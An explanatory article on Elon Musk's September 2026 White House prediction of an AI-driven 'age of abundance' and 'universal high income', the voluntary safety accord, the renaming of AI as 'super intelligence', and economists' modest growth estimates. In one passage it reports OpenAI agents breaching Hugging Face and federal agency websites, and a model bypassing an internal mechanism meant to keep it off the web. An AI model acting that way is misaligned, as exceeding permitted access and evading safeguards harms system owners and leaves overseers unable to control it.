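# Elon Musk's prediction of an AI "age of abundance" at the White House, September 2026

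## The White House meeting of 29 September 2026 and what Musk said there

On 29 September 2026, Elon Musk told reporters outside the White House that advanced artificial intelligence and robots will most likely make everyone in the world better off. He had just come from a lunch that President Donald Trump gave for the leaders of the American technology industry. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla, which is developing the Optimus robot, and the rocket company SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023. He thinks the most likely future is an "age of abundance", in which machines will make more goods and services than people can use and everyone will receive a "universal high income".

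Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of mental tasks a human can, though not necessarily better than a talented person. For physical work, Musk counts on humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body and can, at least in principle, work in the places and with the tools that people built for themselves. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone that is enough for basic needs. Universal high income (UHI) is Musk's phrase for a payment to everyone, made possible by machine production, that supports a high standard of living.

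"Superintelligence" is easy to confuse with "super intelligence", or SI, which Trump made the US government's name for all AI, including existing chatbots, in an order he signed that same day. A federal agency can therefore now use "super intelligence" to describe software that is nowhere near superintelligence. Musk used both terms in one short set of remarks.

### The "Golden Age" event and the lunch

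The administration held a daylong event in Washington to celebrate a "Golden Age" that it says AI is fuelling. At the event, Trump launched America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot that helps people navigate government services. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the launch took place in the morning. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Americans might soon be able to apply for a first passport on the site without visiting an office (Kinnard et al., 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*, Associated Press). Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution.

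Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, co-hosted the lunch that followed in the East Room. Trump posted the seating chart online. He put Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on his right and Musk on his left. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, sat near them, as did the chief executives of Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Microsoft (Satya Nadella), Google (Sundar Pichai) and the AI developer Anthropic (Dario Amodei). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent its president, Greg Brockman, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was at the company's annual conference in San Francisco.

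Reports of the number of guests differ, depending on whether they counted officials or only business people. Axios obtained an RSVP list of 31 names, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*, described as a mix of executives and officials. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, also gives 31 and adds that only two of the guests were women: Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. Counting only business people, Stanciuc (2026), in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*, wrote of "more than two dozen" technology leaders. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) gives "nearly two dozen", while Kanchwala, in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*,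 put 30 top executives at the summit. Kanchwala's figure looks too high. The administration's team included Wiles, Vice President JD Vance, two cabinet members and the head of NASA, so if all five were on the list of 31, at most 26 of the names were executives.

The lunch came at a difficult time for the AI industry. Voters were pressing members of Congress to curb AI, partly out of fear for their jobs, and OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had been getting into systems they were not supposed to access. In July they breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The weekend before the lunch, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, and on the Monday it cancelled the release of its latest model, according to The New Indian Express. Earlier in September, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for a slower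 pace or for time to let safety measures catch up.

The mood seems to have stayed good despite this. "Unbelievable feeling in this room," Trump said in the East Room, with the executives standing behind him. One chief executive who attended said that Amodei had raised safety concerns during the talks. The group also discussed data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, and opposition to them in the towns where companies want to build. Trump said the executives had agreed to win people over by giving money to local schools or working to lower energy costs.

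### Trump's case for self-regulation

After lunch, Trump and some of the guests met reporters in front of the West Wing. He announced that the companies had signed a voluntary safety accord, and he defended leaving safety largely to them. The executives "understand that they have to self-police", he said, adding that the country already has a form of regulation in the Department of Justice and the FBI. Stanciuc reported that Trump prefers to let the industry set its own guidelines because he wants to keep the United States ahead of China and has treated the direst warnings about AI as a hoax.

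The point about the Justice Department is weaker than it sounds, because prosecutors and the FBI enforce existing laws, usually after the damage is done. Neither is responsible for checking an AI model before a company releases it, a gap that supporters of new rules want to fill.

### Musk's remarks

Musk spoke at the same briefing, standing with Trump, Zuckerberg and Johnson. His remarks are known from press reports, which agree on the substance but differ in small details.

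Musk began by praising "the positive benefits of AI, or SI, pardon me", and someone nearby supplied the word "Superintelligence", according to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc describes this as a correction to the name that Trump had signed into policy that day. Musk probably used the name shortly before it became official. Kinnard was already quoting Trump's comments from outside the West Wing in a report timed at 4:21 pm, and the White House did not post the renaming order until 5:17 pm. But Trump had been promoting the new name since the previous week, so everyone at the lunch would have known it.

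Musk then said, "I think by far the most likely outcome is an age of abundance," in which people have not just a universal basic income but a "universal high income". Kanchwala prints "far", "age of abundance" and "high" in capitals, presumably because Musk stressed them. Musk didn't say that abundance was certain, and in Kanchwala's account he didn't give a date for it or say where the money would come from.

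He then said that once there are robots and superintelligence, "everyone in the world can have better medical care than anyone here, including me". This is a large promise, since the people around him included some of the richest on Earth. "And wouldn't that be wonderful?" he asked, according to Hilotin's *Elon Musk*.

"Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called back.

The reporter's objection makes most sense in the United States, where a large share of working-age people get health insurance through an employer. Someone there who loses a job to a machine may also lose access to medical care, however good that care has become. Musk responded about jobs rather than access to care. "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed," he said, and gave an example: "Being a computer used to be a job." Before electronic machines, companies and laboratories filled whole buildings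 with people who did calculations by hand, such as working out bank interest. Digital computers took over that work, and Musk doubted that anyone was "pining to go back" to it.

That reply addresses whether people will find other work, but not what happens to those who don't, or who wait years for it, and whether they could still pay for care. UHI would presumably be Musk's answer, but he did not connect the two in the exchange as reporters recorded it.

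According to Kanchwala, Musk also said, citing Trump, that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was strong, and he expected roles to evolve without mass job loss. These conditions are limited evidence for his predictions, because the age of abundance depends on superintelligence and very large numbers of robots, and neither had reached the labour market by September 2026.

None of this was new for Musk. Hilotin traces "universal high income" to a conversation with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in 2023. The day before the lunch, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) reported his advice to young people to study broadly for the same future. The setting was new, because he made the prediction beside a president who had just declined to regulate AI, and minutes after a discussion of its dangers.

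### What Amodei, Huang and Karp said

Other guests emphasized the risks of AI. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, told CNBC on his way in, "We have to take responsibility for the dangers we're aware of." Amodei told reporters that the technology poses "very real risks" and that talks on how to deal with them were still going on. He signed the accord but called it only "a start".

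Huang denied that there was a trade-off. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said, as quoted by Basu. "Safety is how trust is earned." He and Zuckerberg had played down the fear of runaway AI in the preceding weeks, and both stressed that each company should answer for the safety of its own products. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg spoke at the White House of the layers of auditing and controls the companies had accepted, and of the need to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended.

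The people at the table disagreed about how much danger there is, and nearly everything they said in public was about danger and trust. Musk's remarks were unusual in being almost entirely about the benefits.

### The voluntary accord

Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Press accounts differ on the number of signers, mostly because reporters counted different things. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) first lists five chief executives (Huang, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk and Amodei) and then adds Brockman, OpenAI's president. Trump also signed, for a total of seven signatures. That afternoon, before the text was released, he had spoken of a "large group" of AI leaders, in Kinnard's paraphrase. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella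 and Bezos were at the lunch.

Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social, late that Tuesday. It is very short. Basu calls it a one-page pact and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a two-page one, the second page being the signatures. Its subject is frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at any given time, and it sets out four layers of control for the companies that train and deploy them:

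- The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their developers intend), both in training and after release. This includes risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and the company should make sure that its models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
- A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they turn up.
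- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them whether or not that happens.

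Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and it creates no new regulatory duties. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, nonetheless presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. It is doubtful that the accord will change much in practice. Deutscher observes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that these do not always work. In August OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The outside auditor and the board committee could still help if the companies give them real access. Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person committee on AI safety, though he named no members, and that he would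 appoint an "AI czar" by the end of the week.

### The order renaming AI

Compton (2026) makes clear in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the renaming order is separate from the accord. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, mistook the accord's page of executives' signatures for part of the order. The order is a presidential instruction to the government. The White House published it that afternoon as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) and followed it within minutes with a *Fact Sheet* (2026).

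Trump had tried out the name the week before at the United Nations General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On the day of the lunch, he told reporters he was using the name "because it's not artificial".

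Federal agencies must now use "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. As Stanciuc explains, the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, so nothing changes in substance. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

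## Musk's argument for an age of abundance

At the White House, Musk gave reporters a conclusion and very little of the reasoning behind it. The reasoning is scattered over long interviews since late 2025, mostly with friendly hosts, and a few posts on X, the social network he owns. Put together in its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. AI will become better than people at all mental work.
2. Humanoid robots will extend that ability to physical work.
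3. Robots will help to build more robots, so the number of human workers will no longer limit what the world can produce.
4. The cost of nearly everything will fall towards the cost of materials and energy.
5. Output will grow until there is more than people want.
6. Everyone can then have a high income.

Musk predicts this abundance only in what he calls the "benign scenario", in which the machines go on serving people, and he said in July 2026 that a global nuclear war could derail it, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of part of his interview with The Economist.

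### Machines that do all the work

Musk expects AI to replace office work first, because software can do it without a body. In January 2026 he told Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Moonshots*, that AI could already do half or more of the jobs that involve only information. He thought people kept those jobs out of inertia and would lose them once companies that used more AI began to outcompete those that used less. In the transcript, published by The Singju Post (2026), he also predicts AGI within the year and, by 2030, AI more intelligent than all humans combined.

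Musk bases this mostly on the speed of progress. In September he told China's state broadcaster that he sometimes sees a major breakthrough before going to bed, wakes up to another and hears of a third by lunchtime. *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！* (陈, 2026) gives the full text of that interview in Chinese. Progress at that pace is a good reason to expect more of it, but the claim that AI will pass people at every kind of mental work by 2030 is an extrapolation.

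Software can't cook a meal or build a house, so the forecast also depends on robots. Musk expects them to improve very quickly because three things are growing exponentially: the ability of AI software, the power of AI chips and the dexterity of the machinery. He told Diamandis that a robot's usefulness is all three multiplied together. If each factor doubled every two years, the product would grow eightfold in that time. But one weak factor holds down the whole product, so a robot with excellent software and clumsy hands would still be bad at plumbing. Musk gave no figures for dexterity, and Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* that Tesla has repeatedly delayed production of its Optimus robot.

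The largest gains would come once robots can work in robot factories. Musk said in the Chinese interview that population size has capped output for all of human history. A person works perhaps 40 to 50 hours a week for about 40 years. A robot, he said, can start on the day it leaves the factory and work all 168 hours of the week. At a human pace, one robot would then do the work of roughly four people.

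Musk reduced this to a formula at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2026. According to the Forum's transcript, he said that economic output is the average productivity per robot times the number of robots. The number of human workers grows slowly because each one takes about two decades to raise and educate, but the number of robots can grow as fast as factories can build them. If robots also staff the factories, each new robot speeds up production of the next.

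Musk described the full loop to Nikhil Kamath, an Indian investor and podcaster, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. AI and robots would mine raw materials and make chips, solar panels and more robots. Once "that cycle is complete", he said, it would separate from the conventional economy.

Musk acknowledges obstacles. He said that robots are not yet building robots ("not right now but will be") and that manufacturing is "very difficult", and he agreed with Diamandis that metal supply would be a constraint. At Davos he named electricity as the limit on AI, because chip production was growing exponentially while most countries were adding only a few per cent to their power supply each year.

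Musk assumes that robots will eventually do every step. If people still have to do one of them, the whole loop can run only as fast as they do. An example Musk gave Diamandis illustrates this, although he was making a different point. He said that a spreadsheet in which people worked out even a few cells by hand could not compete with one calculated entirely by computer. A robot industry would be slowed in the same way if it had to wait for human miners, or for a human official to approve the mine.

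### Cheap goods and limited wants

Diamandis said on *Moonshots* that if machines do all the work, a producer has no wages to pay. The remaining costs are materials, energy and the machines themselves, which other machines will have made from materials and energy. Musk replied that his best guess was that "prices will drop".

Musk talks most about energy. He said at Davos that solar panels covering a square of about 100 miles by 100 miles could power the whole United States. He also wants to put solar-powered AI satellites into space. He told Diamandis that capturing a millionth of the sun's energy would provide more than a thousand times what anyone could produce on Earth, but that humanity is very far from doing so.

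Musk's argument about prices relies on competition. At Davos, Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, asked him whether the gains would be broad or narrow. Musk answered that they would naturally be "very broad", because AI companies want as many customers as they can get and the cost of AI is plummeting. When Fink remarked that open models, which anyone can download, are now everywhere, Musk agreed and said they were perhaps a year behind the closed ones. The argument is reasonable for AI software but weaker for things that a competitor can't copy, such as land in a city or a patented drug, because an owner without rivals can keep the price high even if production costs very little.

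Abundance in Musk's sense requires machines to produce more than people want, which is a bigger claim than that falling costs would make people richer. He expects this because he predicts that robots will outnumber people and because he thinks human wants are limited. He told Kamath that people can only eat so much and that nobody needs ten marshmallows. In the Chinese interview, he said that human demand is finite "within reasonable bounds" and that robots would start doing other things on their own after they had met it. He gave the example of a castle, saying that anyone who wants one can have robots build it.

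Kamath objected that people compete, and much of what they want is to have more than others, so "enough is not enough". Musk said he wasn't exactly sure what people would compete for, since nobody can see past the arrival of such powerful AI. Economists use the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people not having them, and robots can't make these plentiful. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that Musk stood by his prediction when users on X asked how everyone could have a penthouse. Robots could build more towers and a very large number of comfortable flats, but they couldn't put everyone on the top floor. Musk's prediction of abundance is much more plausible for food, clothing, housing and care than for everything a person might want.

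The last step in Musk's argument is to get the goods to people who no longer earn wages. The Chinese interviewer asked how the world would stop a few technology giants from monopolising resources. Musk answered that there would be too many robots for a few people to hoard. That would mean there is enough to go round, but owners can have far more than they need and still charge for it. Diamandis had raised a similar point in January, saying that somebody has to be able to buy what the machines produce. Musk replied that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years "it won't matter".

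### What a universal high income would be

Supporters of universal basic income (UBI) usually want to guarantee a minimum income within the existing economy, whereas Musk's universal high income (UHI) presupposes a far larger one. At the Viva Technology conference in Paris in May 2024, Musk said there would be universal high income, "not universal basic income", and no shortage of goods or services. BIEN (2026), an international network of people interested in basic income, describes his government cheques as a long-term plan for a world of abundance, which distinguishes them from temporary support for people between jobs.

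How it would work is much less clear, because Musk has given at least four different accounts.

One part of the argument is that prices will fall. Diamandis suggested on *Moonshots* that universal high income was not about taxation and redistribution, and Musk agreed. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* describes the concept similarly, with robots lowering costs until everyone can afford the good life. This works for people with some income, but someone with no income still can't buy a loaf of bread if its price falls from four dollars to forty cents.

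Later in the same conversation, Musk raised government payments as a solution to that problem. The government could "issue checks to everybody", he said, as it had during the COVID pandemic, so that nobody would starve. On 17 April 2026 he proposed a universal high income on X, to be paid by federal cheque. He wrote that it was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI and would not cause inflation. The post drew more than 32 million views within hours, according to The Washington Times (2026), and Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* reports that he pinned it to the top of his account. In June he repeated the idea during a discussion of government oversight of AI: "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury." Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*, notes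 that he offered no framework, funding mechanism or timeline.

By July, Musk had returned to the idea of redistribution. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he thought large-scale redistribution of wealth might be necessary to create UHI, and that he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax". He also said in that interview that money would be irrelevant in a decade.

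In the fourth account, nobody needs to be given money, because people ask machines for goods and the machines provide them. Diamandis asked whether "universal high stuff" might be a better name, and Musk said yes. Musk also spoke of an income that amounts to having whatever you want.

These accounts could describe stages, with cheques first and the end of money later, but they differ on who would pay and who would decide. The first leaves both questions to markets, cheques and taxes leave them to governments, and a world without money would leave them to whoever controls the robots. Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, notes that Musk's call in July to "issue people checks" included no amount, eligibility rules or legislative proposal. Fortune (2026) had found in February that he had said little about what his universal income would look like. Musk told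 Diamandis, "It's not like I got this all figured out," and said he was open to ideas.

Barrington also distinguishes UHI, which would share out goods that machines have yet to make, from an earlier plan for cheques that would have returned money the government had saved. In February 2025 Trump said he was considering giving Americans a fifth of the savings from DOGE, the cost-cutting drive that Musk then led. Supporters imagined up to $5,000 per taxpaying household, and Musk said he would check with the president.

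It is also unclear how universal the income would be. At the White House, Musk promised better medical care to "everyone in the world", but the US Treasury sends cheques mainly to Americans. He told Kamath that he expects countries to become "sort of anachronistic". Until then, a person in Nigeria or Bangladesh would need either a government that could afford to pay them or prices so low that they would not need the money.

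### The debt to the Culture novels

Musk's picture of a world without money comes largely from fiction. He told Kamath that the Culture novels, by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, were the best imagining of this future he had read, and recommended them to the audience. The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy, where superintelligent machines do the necessary work and people can have more or less what they like. Rogelberg reports that Musk told a US-Saudi investment forum in November 2025, "In those books, money doesn't exist."

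Musk regards money as an information system for allocating labour, so he thinks it would disappear if machines supplied all the labour. He points out that a trillion dollars would be useless on a desert island with nobody to hire. He told Kamath that energy would become the real currency because no government can create it by passing a law. But a currency is useful only where something is scarce, and if energy is scarce, people still need some way to decide who gets it.

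Banks's novels offer little guidance on how to reach abundance, since they are set thousands of years after the Culture began. Banks called himself a socialist, and no company owns the machines that run the Culture. Musk takes his picture of abundance from the novels, but his plan for reaching it starts with robots that Tesla makes and sells.

### How the prediction has changed since 2017

At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, Musk said that some kind of universal basic income would be necessary as machines took over more jobs. He already expected automation to make goods plentiful and cheap, but thought it would be harder to give people without work a sense of meaning.

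By June 2023 Musk was predicting an "age of abundance", in a forecast that Fore links to, and by that November he was predicting a universal high income rather than a basic one. He told Rishi Sunak that there would come a point where "no job is needed" because AI could do everything, according to Taylor (2023), *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*. Six months later, at Viva Technology, he put the chance of this at 80%, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. In that benign scenario, he said, "probably none of us will have a job", though anyone who wanted one could treat it as a hobby. He also returned to the question of meaning, suggesting that people might still have a role in giving meaning to AI.

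Musk began giving dates for his prediction in late 2025. At the US-Saudi forum he said that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the back garden, which is harder than going to the shop but enjoyable for some people. He told Kamath that work would be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as few as 10 or 15, and acknowledged that people could replay the recording in 20 years and call the prediction ridiculous. In December he wrote on X that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money".

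When asked on *Moonshots* in January how to reach universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk predicted both, because so much change would frighten people. At Davos later that month, he argued that work would have to become optional. "You can't have work that has to be done and amazing abundance for all," he told Fink. He meant that if the economy still needs human work that only some people can do, the gains won't be widely shared. When Fink asked him to look 10 or 20 years ahead, Musk said he didn't know what would happen in 10 years.

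By the summer, Musk was more certain. In a clip from June, he told Diamandis that AI and robots would "run out of things to do for humans" and that money would stop being relevant "at some point" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status*). In the interview that The Economist published in July, he said the most likely outcome was an age of "amazing abundance where anyone can have anything they can think of", and he invited people to see where things stood in 2036.

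Fore writes that Musk has kept pushing back the timeline. His forecasts for AI and robots did slip during 2026, but only slightly. In January he was confident that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030; by July he was saying "around five years", or 2031. In January he also called 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040 a low number. In September he expected at least a billion within 10 years, perhaps 10 billion in 15 years and perhaps 100 billion in 20, so the number he had called low for 2040 was now his estimate for 2041. *央视财经专访马斯克，这些热点问题回应了！* (央视网, 2026) has the same September figures. He based the growth on the number of robots roughly doubling every year, but that would turn a billion into 32 billion after five more years and about a trillion after ten, so the figures were probably loose guesses.

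Musk also shortened his forecast for the end of money from 10 to 20 years to about 10. His forecasts of a billion robots and the end of money for 2036 do not fit together well. A billion robots working around the clock at a human pace would work about as many hours as the roughly 3.6 billion people who now have jobs. Doubling the workforce would make the world much richer, but it would not come close to giving everyone anything they can think of. For that, the robots would have to be much faster than people, or AI working purely as software would have to supply most of the abundance. Musk's larger figures for the 2040s fit his conclusion better.

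In the September interview, Musk put the chance of the good future at 90%, up from 80% in 2024, and the chance that AI replaces humanity at 10%. He didn't explain either figure. When The Economist's editor asked in July whether he still saw a 10 to 20% chance of killer robots ending humanity, he said only that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to "look on the bright side". In both January interviews, he said that for quality of life it is better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. Even if that is good advice for living, it is a poor way to estimate a probability, and it suggests that some of the 10-point increase reflects a change of attitude rather than new evidence.

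Musk has become more reassuring about work. In the September interview he still thought money might lose its meaning, but he also described a future with many new companies, in which one person directs hundreds or thousands of robots and software agents, which sounds like a job. A few days later he told reporters at the White House that jobs would change as they always had, citing human computers as proof. On *Moonshots* in January, he had used the same example, with a laptop outperforming a skyscraper full of clerks, to argue that companies run entirely by AI would "demolish" companies that still employed people.

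## Economists who expect much smaller gains

Musk expects machines to produce more than people want, perhaps within ten years. Several prominent economists expect AI to make rich countries only modestly richer over the same period. Most accept that AI is improving very quickly, but they doubt that it will increase the output of goods and services nearly as fast.

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released that year, he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Total factor productivity is how much a country produces per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists use its growth to measure technical progress.

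### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. The productivity gain equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over, times the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if laundry makes up 10% of a hotel's costs and a new machine makes laundry 20% cheaper, the hotel saves 2% overall.

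MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs. They are easiest to follow for every $100 of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output:

- Tasks that AI could do or help with account for $20.
- Companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves $4.60.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, or about $2.46.
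- AI saves 27% of that labour cost, or about 66 cents.

The 0.66% gain comes from saving 66 cents on every $100. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Part of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
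| Labour cost saved on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain in ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply, so someone who thinks Acemoglu was somewhat too cautious about everything will get a much larger estimate. Doubling his first three inputs, for example, gives a gain of 5.3% in ten years.

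The formula also limits how large a gain it can predict. Even if AI did every task in the economy and removed the whole cost of labour, it would give a one-time gain of a little over 50%, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and the calculation leaves out machines that build more machines. It also counts only savings on things people already do, so gains from new drugs or new kinds of product would be extra. Acemoglu's calculation is therefore a sensible way to estimate what office software will add over a decade, but it can't test Musk's prediction, which depends on robots making robots.

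### What Acemoglu has said since 2024

When Acemoglu wrote his paper, AI consisted mostly of chatbots that answered one request at a time, and he took his inputs from the studies available then. The agents of 2026 can work for hours on their own, so his figures for how many tasks AI can do, and how much it saves on them, are probably too low now.

Acemoglu has changed his forecast very little. His paper still gave the 0.66% figure when *Economic Policy* published it in 2025, and it argued that even this might be too high. In April 2026 he said that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years, contrary to Amodei's and Altman's predictions (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). Two months later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported his estimate for the next decade as roughly 0.55% in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless'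 AI discourse*.

The economist Tyler Cowen pressed Daron Acemoglu on his estimates in July, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Acemoglu said he would now revise the numbers up "a little bit, but not radically". He said AI models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that let ordinary companies use them had developed "pretty sluggishly".

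Cowen suggested that AI should do at least as well as the computer boom of the late 1990s, which added half a percentage point or more to annual productivity growth. Acemoglu replied that this would be "an amazing thing", but that companies had spent about 20 years investing before that boom. Averaged over around 1980 to 2008, productivity growth was not especially fast. He expects the decade to 2034 to look similar, with one or two very good years.

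That July, Acemoglu also joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in signing an open letter about an AI transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports. The letter called for research and guardrails before such a change arrives. He could sign it and still forecast small gains over one decade, especially since he told Cowen that the future was much more uncertain than usual.

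He is also sceptical about where the technology is heading. In posts that Gans (2026) collected in October as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean something general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings, and he thinks people confuse it with the ability to pursue goals independently.

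Acemoglu's low estimate now rests mainly on slow adoption. That is reasonable to expect after the experience with computers, but adoption could speed up quickly. Acemoglu told Cowen that agents might help create the missing applications within two or three years, and that this would be "a game-changer".

### How bottlenecks slow growth

Even if every company adopted AI tomorrow, the tasks it can't do would limit the gains. Suppose a surveyor spends five hours inspecting a house and five writing the report. If AI made the writing instantaneous, the surveyor could produce twice as many reports. That is a large gain, but further improvements in AI writing wouldn't increase it, because each house would still take five hours to inspect.

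Economists call tasks complements when more of one can't make up for a lack of another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when tasks are hard to swap. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit total output. Jones and Tonetti call these scarce tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, work out what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, and the elasticity of substitution is σ, total output is multiplied by

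(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then consider half of all paid work, about a third of GDP, as a stand-in for everything someone could do remotely on a computer. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in all of that work would raise GDP by just under 20%.

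These results depend heavily on the elasticity. In the second example, output rises by 50% if the elasticity is 0.5 and more than triples if it is 0.75. If it is 1, the gain is infinite. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

Jones and Tonetti have some historical evidence for weak links. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had improved as they really did, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. By their estimate, improving existing machines achieved little until companies also used machines for more kinds of work. The exact figure is uncertain because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement".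 The figure also falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1.

Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. The disagreement with Musk is about timing, which is also the focus of Conversable Economist's summary of the essay, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

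In this kind of model, even a small share of tasks that only people can do greatly limits the gains. Suppose people must always do 5% of tasks, such as teaching kindergarten or caring for patients with dementia. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely good machines for the other 95% would multiply output by only about 3.6. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had made a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), building on the economist William Baumol's observation that activities with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of a growing economy.

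An economy 3.6 times as large would be very good for most people, but it would not give everyone whatever they can think of. Musk would presumably reply that robots will also run kindergartens.

### What happens if machines can do everything

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. Economists who study full automation assume these away by modelling machines that can eventually do every task production needs, including physical tasks and building more machines. That assumption changes the predicted result from a gain of a few per cent to explosive growth.

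In today's economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last unless there are more workers to go with it. That limit disappears if machines need no workers. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $40 of goods a year without human help. If a fifth of the output, $8, goes into new machines and $5 worth of old ones wear out, the stock of machines grows by 3% a year, and so does output.

Those proportions are close to the ones Jones and Tonetti use for the present economy, so full automation need not be dramatic at first. But if the same machines produced four times as much, growth would be 27% a year. If they also kept improving, growth would keep accelerating. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060, a mathematical result that no real economy could reach. When they assume instead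 that AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

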